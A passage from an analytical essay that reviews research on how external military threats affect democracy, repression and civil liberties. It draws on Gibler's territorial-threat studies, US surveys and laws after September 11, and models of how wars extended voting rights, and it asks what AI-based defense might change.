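On the other hand, a democracy with hostile neighbors often has other problems too, such as an influx of refugees, smuggled weapons, weak trade and a recent history of coups. Researchers can control for some of these but probably not all. The study also covers only complete democratic failure. A country can lose a good deal of liberty, through surveillance or a packed court, and still count as a democracy on any yes-or-no measure.

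### How large are the effects?

In posts about his 2012 book for the Monkey Cage, a political science blog, Gibler reported that, after adjusting for wealth and population, the average country adds more than 100,000 military personnel when another state disputes its homeland territory. He linked such increases to a 20 to 30 percent rise in repression over the three years after the dispute. He also linked rivalries over territory to a loss of more than 5 percent a year in the number of checks on the executive, meaning the people and institutions that can block its decisions.

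Gibler estimated the effect of a conflict as long as the one over Manchukuo, the puppet state that Japan set up in northeastern China in the 1930s. At a loss of 5 percent a year, about half of the checks would be gone after fourteen years. This assumes a constant rate of loss, which seems doubtful. A government might lose its weakest checks quickly, while a strong supreme court or a federal system lasted much longer.

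The 100,000 figure is an average that can depend heavily on a few very large armies, so it doesn't show what a typical country does. Estonia, for example, has about 1.4 million people and could not add that many soldiers.

Gibler also found that, since 1960, no non-democracy had a significant, active opposition party while another state was targeting its territory. But such parties are uncommon in non-democracies at any time. To tell whether the threats mattered, we would need to know how many of the threatened states had an active opposition before the threat began and lost it afterward.

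### A new measure of threat

Much of this evidence comes from Gibler and his co-authors, who measure threat through territory. *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression* (Artabe, Chapa and colleagues, 2023) is by a separate group and uses a broader measure of threat. It examines how threat affects torture, political imprisonment, disappearances and killings by the state. Freedom from these abuses is a central part of civil liberty, though a government can be illiberal without committing them, for example by censoring the press and weakening the courts.

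They expected threat to have two opposite effects. It gives leaders an excuse to attack their opponents, because a frightened public will tolerate more. It also pushes leaders to collect more taxes and build a better administration, which should reduce abuse. A government with more money can pay its police properly, train them and punish those who break the rules. Leaders who rely on taxes may also have to listen more to taxpayers.

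Their example was Ukraine. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the government introduced a war tax and reformed the civil service, which should have made it easier to control the security forces. But the threat also gave its leaders a justification for acting against pro-Russian politicians such as Viktor Medvedchuk, whom prosecutors charged with treason in 2021.

Nobody can observe threat directly, so Artabe and colleagues estimated it from six signs: whether a state had a rival, whether another state claimed some of its land, whether it lay between two rivals, how many borders it had, how much its non-allied neighbors spent on their militaries, and how long ago another state last targeted it in a militarized dispute. Their statistical model gave more weight to the signs that best matched the rest. It gave territorial claims the most weight, which fits Gibler's view that land matters most.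 Madagascar scored low, and Syria and Iraq scored high.

The main analysis covered developing countries from 1980 to 2016, with about 3,000 observations, each of one country in one year. Artabe and colleagues compared each country with itself, so the results do not come from Syria being more dangerous and more repressive than Madagascar. They also adjusted for changes that affected all countries in the same year.

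An increase of one standard deviation in threat, a typical difference between scores, raised repression by 14 percent of a standard deviation. State capacity, such as taxation and administration, also rose with threat and reduced repression, but this indirect effect was only about a fifteenth as large as the direct one.

The effect is real but modest. In the same model, one additional point of threat went with a rise in repression, but a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 on V-Dem's electoral index went with a fall more than twice as large. One point of threat is a large difference, since all countries score between about -1.8 and 1.8.

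Artabe and colleagues reran the analysis on other groups of countries and over a longer period, and reported the results in their article's appendix. The numbers below are changes in the repression score for each additional point of threat.

| Sample | Direct effect | Indirect effect, through state capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries, 1980–2016 (main result) | 0.311 | -0.020 |
| All countries, 1980–2016 | 0.303 | -0.010 |
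| OECD countries only | 0.196 | 0.005 (could be zero) |
| Democracies only | 0.256 | -0.005 (could be zero) |
| Non-democracies only | 0.423 | -0.026 |
| Developing countries, 1960–2016 | 0.125 | -0.009 |

Threat was also associated with more repression in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in democracies generally, so rich and democratic countries don't seem to be exempt. In a separate test that used a continuous democracy score, the effect was strongest in the most autocratic and most democratic countries and weaker in between. Artabe and colleagues called this "surprising and puzzling" and offered no explanation.

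Extending the data back to 1960 reduced the direct effect by more than half. Threat may have mattered less in the earlier decades, or the older records of repression may be worse, since several of the sources behind the repression score begin only around 1980.

### How much depends on the measure?

When Artabe and colleagues used an older measure of threat, however, they found no relationship between threat and either state capacity or repression. For that measure, the economist William Nordhaus and the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett had estimated each country's risk of getting into a deadly militarized dispute.

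There are two plausible reasons for this. First, Nordhaus and his colleagues counted the risk of conflict whichever side started it, so a state planning to attack its neighbor also counted as threatened, and planning an attack may affect a country's domestic politics differently from preparing to defend against one. Second, their measure is poor at tracking change within a country, so a study of such changes could hardly find an effect with it. The measure shows which countries are more likely to become targets, but changes in one country's score did not help predict whether another state would target it.

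The second reason seems to me the better explanation of the null result, but it also raises a question about the new measure.

Most of the six signs rarely change within a country, because a state's borders, rivals and position between other states usually stay the same for decades. Much of the year-to-year movement in a country's score therefore probably comes from the two signs that change often, its neighbors' military spending and the time since another state last targeted it. When Artabe and colleagues tested each sign separately, neighbors' spending had no clear link to repression, but a recent dispute did. Countries also became less repressive as they gained borders, the opposite of what the researchers expected. So the main result may reflect actual confrontations more than the quiet, unresolved threats that Gibler's theory emphasizes.

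Cause and effect are also hardest to separate in confrontations. Threats often arise outside the threatened country, and Artabe and colleagues assume that they mostly do. But a government that persecutes a minority may provoke a neighbor that shares the minority's language, and a ruler who wants an excuse for a crackdown may provoke an enemy on purpose, as the Seoul court found that Yoon had done.

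Another choice in the study may have made the effect look too small. Artabe and colleagues adjusted for how democratic each country was, since democracies repress less. But if Gibler is right that threat also makes countries less democratic, some of its effect on repression would come from the loss of democracy, and the adjustment would remove that part.

Better measures won't solve this if researchers use them to answer other questions. In *Power, proximity, and democracy*, Markowitz and Fariss (2018) measured the geopolitical competition that every state faces to explain why some powerful states build forces that can fight far from home. Their measure seems well suited to the problem, but their study doesn't test whether competition makes a state less democratic.

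The evidence that threat builds state capacity is more consistent. In *External Threats, State Capacity, and Civil War*, Gibler and Miller argue that states that survived serious threats to their territory are less likely to have civil wars, because they have stronger governments and a shared national identity. But their definition of a capable government includes the ability to repress dissent, so the peace may come with some loss of liberty.

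### Peace with a neighbor and protection from one

These designs also cannot easily separate the effect of settled borders from other changes after 1945. The average state now faces far fewer territorial claims than it did a century ago, and far more states are democracies. Over the same period, trade grew, colonial empires ended, and American troops and alliances protected much of Western Europe and East Asia. Adjusting for the year removes changes that affected every country equally, but many of these postwar changes affected some regions much more than others. *Geography, Territory, and Conflict* (2020), a review of research on territory, recommends that scholars try to reconcile the competing explanations of the postwar peace.

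Even if settled borders do lead to democracy, that would be evidence about countries whose neighbors stopped wanting their land. AI defense wouldn't change what the neighbors want. On Artabe and colleagues' threat measure, a country with perfect interceptors would look barely safer than before, and its threat score might even rise if its neighbors spent more on their militaries to get past the interceptors.

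## Do frightened publics give up liberties, and do governments give them back?

Gibler's theory depends on frightened citizens looking to their leader for protection and accepting a stronger executive. Comparisons of countries can't test that step directly, because a country could lose the same liberties under a leader who ignored public opinion. Surveys can test it, and they can also show whether people return to their earlier views once the danger seems to have passed.

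### People who live with a territorial dispute

In a 2007 comparison of 33 countries, Marc Hutchison and Gibler found that people were less politically tolerant in countries with disputes over territory than in countries with other kinds of disputes, even after adjusting for differences between individuals. They used the World Values Survey, whose interviewers had people choose the group they liked least from a list between 1995 and 1997, then asked whether its members should be free to hold public office, teach in schools and demonstrate.

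The survey covered many people, but territorial threat varied only between countries, so the comparison rests on 33 cases. Those countries also differed in their institutions. *Determinants of Political Tolerance* (Hazama 2010), a literature review, describes research that found more tolerance in stable democracies and federal states. Gibler thinks threat makes both less likely, so threat may reduce tolerance partly through institutions and not only through fear.

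Hazama also points out a weakness in the question. The group people like least is often an extremist one, such as neo-Nazis. Someone who would keep neo-Nazis out of public office might still defend the rights of an ordinary opposition party.

Hutchison (2014), in *The Independent Effects of Civil Conflict on Domestic Political Tolerance*, found that civil conflict was also associated with lower tolerance across 32 countries. A defense against foreign missiles would not prevent civil conflict.

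"Liberal" here includes limits on the executive as well as tolerance of disliked groups. The dissertation *Territorial threats and individual attitudes of leadership, corruption and quality of life* concluded that people under territorial threat prefer strong leaders with wide discretion. But they do not necessarily trust their current leaders more. *Territorial Threat and the Decline of Political Trust in Africa* used 28 surveys in 16 countries between 1999 and 2004 and found evidence against the idea that people rally behind their government when another state threatens their land. Perhaps they blamed the government for failing to protect them.

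### Americans after September 11

The best-known survey on security and civil liberties concerns terrorism, but it is still useful because the researchers asked about specific liberties soon after the September 11 attacks. Interviewers telephoned 1,488 randomly chosen Americans between November 2001 and January 2002. Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, found that the more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties. The effect depended on trust in government, and people with little trust were less willing to trade liberties for security.

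In Hazama's summary, their result came mainly from threat to society and less from threat to the person. So someone who feels safe at home can still favor emergency measures because the country seems to be in danger. If the same is true of foreign attack, an interceptor protecting people's own city might calm them less than an end to the enemy's hostility would.

According to Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002), most survey respondents did not want to give up most liberties, although 84 percent were very or somewhat concerned about another attack. Sixty-six percent opposed government monitoring of telephone calls and e-mail, 77 percent opposed searching terrorism suspects without a warrant, 92 percent opposed investigating nonviolent protesters, and 53 percent opposed holding suspects indefinitely. However,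 54 percent supported a national identity card, 60 percent thought schoolteachers should have no right to criticize anti-terrorism policy in class, and 71 percent wanted to make it a crime to belong to a terrorist organization.

Other surveys from the same months seem to contradict this. In the *Survey on Civil Liberties* (2001), run by the health research organization KFF with National Public Radio and Harvard, the vast majority were willing to give up some civil liberties to fight terrorism. The difference probably comes from the questions, since people who agree to give up "some" liberties while imagining longer airport lines can still object to having their phone calls monitored.

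Gallup repeatedly asked whether the government should take all steps necessary to prevent terrorism, even if that violated the respondent's basic civil liberties. Support fell sharply in 2002, from 47 percent in January to 40 percent in June and 33 percent in September, though a third of the public still agreed. Carlson's *One Year Later, Concern for Civil Liberty Rising* concluded that the public's commitment to civil liberties was returning.

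A survey from late 2002 is weak evidence that support for civil liberties recovered. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Poll Finds Americans Value Civil Liberties* (2003) reported that 60 percent of 800 Americans opposed telephone and e-mail monitoring, and described this as a resurgence. But 66 percent had opposed such monitoring in Davis and Silver's survey a year earlier. The questions probably differed, so the two figures can't show whether opposition rose or fell.

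Trust in government fell too, from more than 60 percent of Americans just after the attacks to about 30 percent by late 2004, according to an article from the Independent Institute, a libertarian research organization. If Davis and Silver were right about trust, this decline would have made people less willing to trade liberty for security even if their fear had not changed.

### How large is the effect?

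Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* combined 326 studies with more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries, converting every result into a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Terrorism had an average correlation of 0.126 with hostility to outsiders, 0.131 with a shift toward conservative or authoritarian views, and 0.090 with rallying around the nation and its leaders.

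These effects are small. Godefroidt illustrates them with a 0-to-100 scale on which people rate how warmly they feel toward a group or party. Someone who starts at a neutral 50 would move by about 7 points. The correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.164, for support for stricter security policies at the expense of civil liberties. Even there, terrorism accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation between people (0.164 squared).

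Even that estimate may be too high. Almost half of the studies compared people at a single time, so their results may partly reflect a tendency of people who already favor strict policing to see more danger around them. When researchers instead exposed people to a specific attack, or compared interviews from before and after one, the correlation with conservative views was only 0.072. The correlation was also lower when at least a day passed between the exposure and the questions, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Only 22 of the 326 studies followed opinion over time, so the evidence is weakest on how long the change lasts.

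Much of this reaction may also be specific to the United States after September 11 rather than common to people in general. The correlation with rallying was 0.155 in American studies and almost zero in Israeli ones. Only seven studies took place outside the West.

A small average shift can still matter politically. If 48 percent of voters already support a surveillance bill, a shift of a few points is enough to pass it. A politician can also restrict liberties more easily when fewer people object, even if most people haven't become authoritarian.

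People don't seem to get used to attacks either. Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez, in *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?*, extended this collection of studies to see whether reactions had weakened as attacks accumulated. Reported effects had shrunk since 2001, but the decline disappeared once they adjusted for differences among the studies, most of the early ones being American and having found unusually strong effects. They also used data from a website that helps British voters choose a party, comparing people who used it in the three days before and after the London Bridge attacks of 2017 and 2019. Both attacks raised support for restrictive security policies by similar amounts.

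The effect of one attack may fade and then return with the next. The people of a country whose defenses stop most missiles or drones but let a few through every year might be far safer than before and still go through repeated periods of alarm.

The loss of liberty also tends to fall on particular groups. *Terrorism and Political Tolerance Toward "Fellow Travelers"*, a study of Israel, found that when the threat was high, right-wing Israelis drew fewer distinctions among groups that the public associates with an enemy. The researchers argue that this intolerance allowed right-wing governments to pass laws limiting the rights of Arab parties and Arab citizens. The majority can lose little of its own freedom this way, which may be why the change looks mild in national averages.

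### Fear of another state

Terrorists can kill people but usually can't occupy a country, and occupation is the danger that matters most in Gibler's theory. Gibler and Hutchison (2013), in *Territorial Issues, Audience Costs, and the Democratic Peace*, add that democracies seldom face this danger, so their citizens tend to care more about the economy and taxes than about conflicts abroad. If the theory is right, studies of terrorism would understate the effect of a hostile army on the border and might overstate the effect of a distant rival.

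In *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations*, Afiq bin Oslan (2025) describes a survey experiment on the United States and China, which are distant rivals. In October 2023, 3,281 American adults read a warning that the risk of conflict with China was higher than at any time since the Cold War, because China was expanding its forces, spying on Americans and capable of cyberattacks on power grids. The warning was the same for everyone except for its source, which was a think tank that leaned Democratic, leaned Republican or was nonpartisan. Bin Oslan expected people to give up more liberty when the think tank leaned toward their own party.

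He then asked six questions, each answered on a seven-point scale. Three were about banning social media platforms, inspecting what people post, and prosecuting Americans who use banned foreign software. The other three were about barring people with foreign ties from office, letting the president ignore the Supreme Court on national security, and limiting immigration from unfriendly countries.

Across the whole sample, the source of the warning made no significant difference on any question. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of banning platforms when the source was Republican or had no party, but the gap was not significant when the source was Democratic. On the Supreme Court question, Republicans who read a warning from a Republican think tank became less willing to let the president ignore the Court. Neither pattern matched Bin Oslan's expectation. For the Court question,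 he suggests that reminders of party made people think about who would use the power, and Joe Biden was president at the time. This explanation is plausible, but he arrived at it after seeing the results.

His experiment can't show how much the threat itself mattered, because every participant received a warning. Still, people who read the nonpartisan warning leaned toward inspecting social media (average 4.7) and against letting the president ignore the Court (average 3.3). Even while thinking about war with China, Americans were more willing to accept surveillance than to remove a legal check on the president.

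Fear of an authoritarian state that censors its press and jails its opponents might also lead people to see free elections and courts as what they are defending, an effect that fear of terrorists lacks. A leader who copied the enemy's methods would then look disloyal. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 could have had this effect on other Europeans, or could have made them want a stronger leader. We can't learn which from studies of terrorism, or from a study in which every participant read a warning about China, since it has no unwarned group for comparison.

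In *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat*, Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues (2020) studied 60,378 people in 56 countries and territories and examined six kinds of threat, including violence, economic hardship and government surveillance. Whether threat went with right-wing beliefs depended on the kind of threat, the political issue and the country. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that AI defense would reduce fear in general. A person who worries less about missiles may start to worry more about the cameras and software that help to stop them.

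### Which powers came back after 2001?

Six weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers to search and monitor people. Only one senator voted against it. Some members worried about making such powers permanent, so they included a sunset clause, under which 16 of the surveillance provisions would expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them.

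This should have been a good test of whether emergency powers lapse, because Gallup's figures had fallen and trust in government had halved by the time Congress had to decide. But in March 2006 Congress made 14 of the Patriot Act's 16 expiring provisions permanent and gave the other two new expiry dates, which it later extended several times.

Some powers did eventually end, but not because Congress thought the danger had passed. The National Security Agency had used one provision to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed this in 2013 by leaking secret documents, and the leak led Congress to end the bulk collection in 2015. The provisions that still had expiry dates lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal in time. In May, President Trump, who was angry about FBI surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened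 to veto the bill that would have revived them, and the House dropped it.

War powers have lasted longer. In September 2001 Congress authorized force against those responsible for the attacks and anyone who had sheltered them. Presidents were still relying on it more than twenty years later, including against groups that did not exist in 2001. *How Has War Shaped American Democracy?* (Evangelista and Crawford, 2025) summarizes an essay by the legal scholar Harold Koh, who blames all three branches of government. He argues that a constant sense of threat gave presidents a reason to act alone, a divided Congress a reason to go along, and courts a reason to defer. Koh, who worked in the Obama administration, recalls that it usually used tools such as special forces, AI and cyberweapons, which the executive could deploy with almost no congressional oversight.

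The courts did resist for a time. Between 2004 and 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that a citizen held as an enemy combatant could challenge his detention, and that foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could too. Evangelista and Crawford call this unusual, because the Court had rarely rejected a president's claims of security powers at the height of earlier wars. But the legal scholar Shirin Sinnar, writing in the same collection, argues that the Court has since retreated.

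Evangelista (2025), in *It Can Happen Here*, the conclusion to that collection, argues that President Trump has used powers the presidency gained during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, although both wars have wound down. His main example is Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations. ICE is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002 in response to the September 11 attacks. In 2025 Congress gave ICE another $74.8 billion, more than most countries spend on their armed forces. Evangelista also thinks the government has stretched the meaning of terrorism. Under George W. Bush, courts began to use terrorism laws to lengthen the sentences of environmental activists who had damaged property without hurting anyone.

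This is good evidence that powers last, but weaker evidence that the wars caused the decline in American democracy. Evangelista lists political polarization and economic inequality as other causes, and no similar country stayed out of those wars to provide a comparison. Some of the powers are far older than 2001. For example, the administration used the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to send Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, which Koh argues the law does not allow. One contributor to the collection, the political scientist Stephen Rockwell, thinks the United States kept and sometimes widened its freedoms through almost constant war in the nineteenth century, though that claim looks much weaker from the point of view of the Native Americans it was fighting.

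The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode while it was under a state of emergency. Some of this must reflect the crises that lead governments to declare emergencies, since a coup attempt or an economic collapse can weaken democracy by itself. Leaders who already want more power also have a motive to declare an emergency, as Yoon did in South Korea. So the figure probably overstates how much harm emergency powers do when an honest government uses them against a real danger. Democracies also restrict civil liberties after some terrorist attacks and not after others, and Rubin tries to explain why in *Freedom and Order*.

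### Why the law can outlast the fear

The rules for passing and repealing laws explain part of this. A frightened public needs to support a new power only for the few weeks it takes to hold a vote. To take the power back, opponents need a new majority, and in the United States they also need the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses. Presidents seldom want to give up their own powers. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the votes to override him.

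A sunset clause ends a government power unless legislators renew it, but they can have a reason to renew it even when most voters are no longer afraid. A legislator who lets a surveillance law expire may lose office if an attack follows, even if the law would not have prevented it. Renewing an unnecessary law will probably bring no such penalty, because voters can't tell whether the law has prevented any attacks.

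New powers also create organizations that depend on them. If the Department of Homeland Security shrank, its staff, its contractors and the members of Congress with department offices in their districts would all lose something. Budgets can hide how lasting these commitments are. The economist Linda Bilmes, whose essay Evangelista and Crawford also summarize, found that four administrations paid for wars through "emergency" spending long after the costs had become predictable. This helped them avoid spending limits and made the money seem temporary.

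It also matters whether people notice the power. During the Second World War the American government censored the press and the mail, and stopped soon after Japan surrendered. Nearly everyone had felt the war, and everyone knew the day it ended. The war on terror had no clear end date, and most Americans never knew whether the government had a record of their phone calls. They could go back to supporting civil liberties, as they did in Gallup's surveys, without noticing that the law had stayed the same.

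Defense by AI would probably resemble the war on terror in this respect. If the defenses stopped attacks but the enemy remained hostile, there would be no surrender and no obvious date to repeal emergency powers. The government could argue that the country was safe only because those powers were still in force, and the public would find that hard to check.

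## Why have some wars widened political rights?

In February 1918, during the First World War, the British Parliament gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women over 30. The electorate grew from 8 million to 21 million. This is hard to explain if danger from abroad only shifts power toward the executive. Other Western countries also widened the vote during or soon after the world wars.

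The German sociologist Max Weber thought that "the basis of democratization is everywhere purely military in character". Rulers who needed ordinary people to fight had to arm them, and people with arms could claim a share of power. Hintze made a similar point about military service and public rights. But this doesn't explain why rulers would grant the vote. A government can conscript men and punish deserters, and if it has to reward its soldiers, it could offer money and keep its power.

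### Why soldiers might not believe a promise of money

*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) presents a mathematical model of why some wars have widened political rights. A rich minority, the elite, starts with all the political power and sets taxes. The poorer majority, the citizens, serve in the army when war comes, and each decides whether to fight hard. If enough do, the country wins. Otherwise, a foreign power takes a fixed share of everyone's income from then on.

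Fighting hard is dangerous, and the army catches only some of those who hold back. So a soldier needs something to lose. In the model, this is a regular payment out of taxes, which everyone gets except people caught shirking. A citizen fights hard if

*chance of getting caught × present value of the payments he would lose ≥ cost to him of fighting hard*

Suppose fighting hard is as bad for a soldier as losing $10,000, and the army catches half of the shirkers. The future payments he would lose if caught then have to be worth at least $20,000 to him today. Money he receives during the war doesn't motivate him, because he gets it before he decides how hard to fight. His effort depends on what he expects the government to do afterward.

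But once the war is over, the elite would rather not keep its promise. Only the fear of another war can make it do so, because citizens it has cheated will not fight for it again. Ticchi and Vindigni assume that a new war is fairly likely just after one ends and less likely after a long peace.

Suppose breaking the promise would save the elite $2 billion a year but lead to a $40 billion defeat if war came. If the chance of war next year is 20 percent, breaking the promise has an expected cost of $8 billion, so the elite keeps it. If the chance has fallen to 1 percent, the expected cost is only $400 million, so the elite breaks it. Soldiers can foresee this, so they don't believe the promise when the elite makes it.

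The elite has to keep its promise of the vote only once, right after the war, when it still fears the next one. From then on, the majority sets the taxes.

The outcome therefore depends on how much the elite would lose in a defeat. If it would lose little, it offers soldiers nothing and accepts defeat. If it would lose an enormous amount, it is afraid enough to keep paying soldiers even in quiet years, so they believe its promise of money and the elite keeps its power. It extends the vote only when the potential loss is in between, and only if fighting is so hard on soldiers that a small payment won't persuade them.

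Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Germany and Britain developed differently. Prussia had no natural frontiers, and its rulers, who later led a united Germany, offered social reforms. Bismarck introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and pensions in 1889, but Prussia kept a voting system that favored the rich until the end of the First World War. The sea protected Britain and the United States, so they had less to lose from defeat, and they extended the vote.

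The model explains why rulers might need to grant the vote to make a promise credible, but the historical cases are weaker support. France was about as exposed to Germany as Germany was to France, yet French men had the vote from 1848. Ticchi and Vindigni attribute Latin America's slow democratization to its lack of total wars, but Uruguay adopted universal male suffrage in its 1918 constitution without fighting one. Once we know what a country's rulers did, we can easily place the threat it faced in the range that fits the model.

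The model also leaves out much of what "liberal" means here. It represents democracy as a majority that sets taxes, and it includes no courts, newspapers or minorities.

### Armies that needed everyone

Soldiers could bargain like this only when rulers needed a lot of them. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) collects figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. In wartime, these countries had on average less than 2 percent of their people under arms in the seventeenth, eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and 3.4 percent in the twentieth.

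Before railways, an army mostly had to live off the land it marched through, so an army of millions would have starved. France first used railways on a large scale in a war in 1859. After that year, wartime armies were about 2 million larger on average, though the two world wars account for much of this. An extra 1,000 kilometers of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops. After 1970, armies shrank by more than a million on average. Onorato and colleagues attribute this to missiles and other precise long-range weapons, but they are more cautious about this finding because great powers have fought few wars since then.

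They found no general jump in army size after 1789, although many historians date the mass army from the French Revolution. Universal conscription, under which the rich could not buy their way out, also came late in most countries: 1868 in Austria, 1874 in Russia, 1905 in France and 1907 in Italy.

If this is right, governments' need for their people depended on military technology as well as on danger. Seventeenth-century Sweden was at war for decades, but its rulers built a huge army by hiring foreigners and so could fight without asking all their own people to serve. Von Knebel (2026) worries in *Tearing at the Seams?* that military automation could also reduce the need for citizens.

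### Did conscripts get the vote?

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the idea on countries that had not yet given all men the vote. They had 1,371 yearly observations and 47 extensions of the vote to poorer men. This is how likely such an extension was in any given year, after adjusting for wealth, urbanization, inequality and other differences:

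| | No conscription | Conscription |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | about 1.5% | 2.3% |
| War | about 1.5% | 11.9% |

Only the combination of conscription and war made a clear difference. The data include just 47 extensions, so the 11.9 percent figure must rest on a small number of cases, but it held up in several other versions of the test.

Ingesson and colleagues also found that conscription did not make countries more likely to become democracies, even just after a war, when armed men were coming home and could have threatened the government. It did not protect democracies from coups either. So wartime conscripts seem to have gained the vote without necessarily gaining an elected government or firmer limits on the executive.

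Germany shows that a country can widen the vote without democratizing. All German men got the vote in 1871, just after the war with France, so Ingesson and colleagues count Germany as a success for their theory. Ticchi and Vindigni use it as their example of a country that did not democratize. Both descriptions are fair, because the parliament German men elected could not remove the government.

Some wartime laws gave the vote to people who served and took it from some who didn't. Britain's 1918 law barred conscientious objectors from voting for five years. In 1917, Canada gave the vote to everyone in its armed forces, including nurses and Indigenous soldiers, and took it from many citizens born in enemy countries.

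Women's suffrage fits the theory less well. Hicks (2013), in *War and the political zeitgeist*, found that twentieth-century countries that fought an external conflict were more than twice as likely to give women the vote afterward. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and votes for women, which makes sense because armies rarely conscripted women. Women's work in factories and hospitals may have helped them win the vote instead. President Wilson told the Senate in 1918 that "we have made partners of the women in this war". But Britain's suffrage law excluded women under 30, including many who had worked in munitions factories.

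A bigger problem is that several countries widened the vote without fighting. Ticchi and Vindigni open with a list of countries that introduced universal suffrage around the time of major wars, but four of them, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, were neutral in the First World War. The list also dates Finland's universal suffrage to 1919, though Finnish men and women won it in 1906, after a general strike.

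Fear of revolution is one alternative explanation. *Workers of the World, Unite!*, a study of European countries between 1820 and 1938, used revolutionary events in neighboring countries to measure this fear and found strong support for the explanation. Sweden's government agreed to universal suffrage within weeks of the German revolution of November 1918. War may still have been an indirect cause, since defeat and hunger helped bring on the revolutions in Russia and Germany. In that case, workers in neutral countries such as Sweden gained political rights as an indirect result of wars fought elsewhere.

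Another possibility is that elites gave poorer people the vote to make their country a tougher opponent. *Democracy and International Conflict* offers a model in which poorer voters support more military spending because they pay less of the tax, so a country that lets them decide will arm more heavily.

### Black Americans and war

The United States is a useful case because Black Americans' rights rose and fell several times under the same constitution. In *The Unsteady March*, Klinkner and Smith argue that Black Americans have made substantial progress toward equality only when three conditions held together: a large war required their labor and military service, the enemy's nature led American leaders to justify the war in terms of equality and democracy, and a protest movement at home could hold those leaders to their word.

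All three held in the Second World War and the early Cold War. According to The New York Review of Books, well over a million Black Americans served in the segregated armed forces. In 1941 the labor leader A. Philip Randolph planned a mass march on Washington, and President Roosevelt banned discrimination in defense industries to prevent the march. In 1944 the Supreme Court struck down the all-white primary elections that had kept Black voters out of Southern politics. A New York Times columnist wrote at the time that the real reason for the ruling was the shared sacrifices of war. In 1948 Randolph said he would urge young Black men to refuse the draft if the army stayed segregated, and a few months later President Truman ordered equal treatment in the armed forces. This is close to Ticchi and Vindigni's model, in which citizens can threaten not to fight the next war.

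The same history also contradicts the model's assumption that the elite can never take the vote back. Black men won the vote after the Civil War, partly because nearly 180,000 of them had fought for the Union. Frederick Douglass had argued for it in 1865 by asking, "Shall we be citizens in war, and aliens in peace?" Southern states then took the vote away from most Black men through violence, poll taxes and literacy tests. By the early 1900s very few Black men in the South could vote, and most remained excluded for generations.

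Military service was not enough to secure rights in the First World War either. More than 350,000 Black Americans served, but in the summer of 1919 white mobs attacked Black people, including veterans, in dozens of cities and towns.

It is less clear how the Second World War brought change. Many writers, including Klinkner and Smith, have assumed that the war made white Americans face the gap between their ideals and segregation, but White (2016) points out that they did not check this against surveys from the 1940s. Randolph's threats could have worked even if white opinion had hardly moved, because Roosevelt and Truman needed workers and soldiers.

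### Wars that brought no such gains

The Soviet Union probably mobilized more people in the Second World War than any other country, with more than 30 million in its armed forces. They won after terrible losses but gained no political rights. Stalin's government sent many soldiers to labor camps after they had survived German captivity. Eritrea has kept much of its population in open-ended national service since its war with Ethiopia began in 1998, and it has never held a national election. Both governments needed large numbers of people but could force them to serve, and no independent party, union or newspaper could demand anything in return.

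Rulers can also offer people benefits other than political rights in return for fighting. The economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni, quoted in Marginal Revolution's blog post *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), argue that governments with mass armies provided public goods, took less from their people and tried to make them feel like one nation. Schools and roads may be good for everyone, but policies to make a population more uniform can be hard on minorities who speak another language.

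Newer wars between states show little sign of either effect on average. *War and Democratic Backsliding* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2026) compared countries involved in 135 conflicts since 1948 with similar countries at peace. Ten years after a conflict began, democracy scores were 13 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. The decline came from civil wars, and wars between states brought none.

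This is evidence against the simple view that fighting another state makes a country less democratic, but it isn't evidence that wars between states still widen rights. Most countries had universal suffrage for much of this period, so there were fewer rights left to gain. Only about a fifth of the conflicts were between states, so a modest effect in either direction would be hard to detect. The study covers fighting, while Gibler thinks much of the damage to democracy comes from long periods of threat without fighting.

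War seems to widen political rights when the defense needs large numbers of citizens who are willing to serve. Their numbers give them bargaining power, and because the defense needs their willing service, rulers can't simply use force instead of bargaining. Citizens also need some way to act together, as Randolph's movement did, or rulers can ignore them individually. Danger alone doesn't create the need for willing citizens or give them a way to act together.

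### Four democracies with dangerous neighbors

External threat mostly hindered democracy in South Korea. The country had a large conscript army and a very dangerous neighbor for decades, but it was a dictatorship for most of the period before 1987. Its military rulers cited the threat from the North to justify jailing opponents, often under the National Security Law of 1948. American troops and aid also made these rulers less dependent on their own people, which Tilly thought was the problem in client states. In 1987 huge protests forced the government to accept direct presidential elections, though the North was as hostile as ever.

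Taiwan's government kept the island under martial law from 1949 to 1987. It did not hold full elections for its national legislature until 1992, and for years it argued that it could not while the Communists held the mainland. The threat from China therefore hindered democracy for about four decades, but it may have helped later. After the United States ended diplomatic relations in 1979, Taiwan depended on American goodwill, and democracy became a good way to keep it. China fired missiles into nearby waters before the first direct presidential election in 1996, and the candidate it most wanted to weaken won easily.

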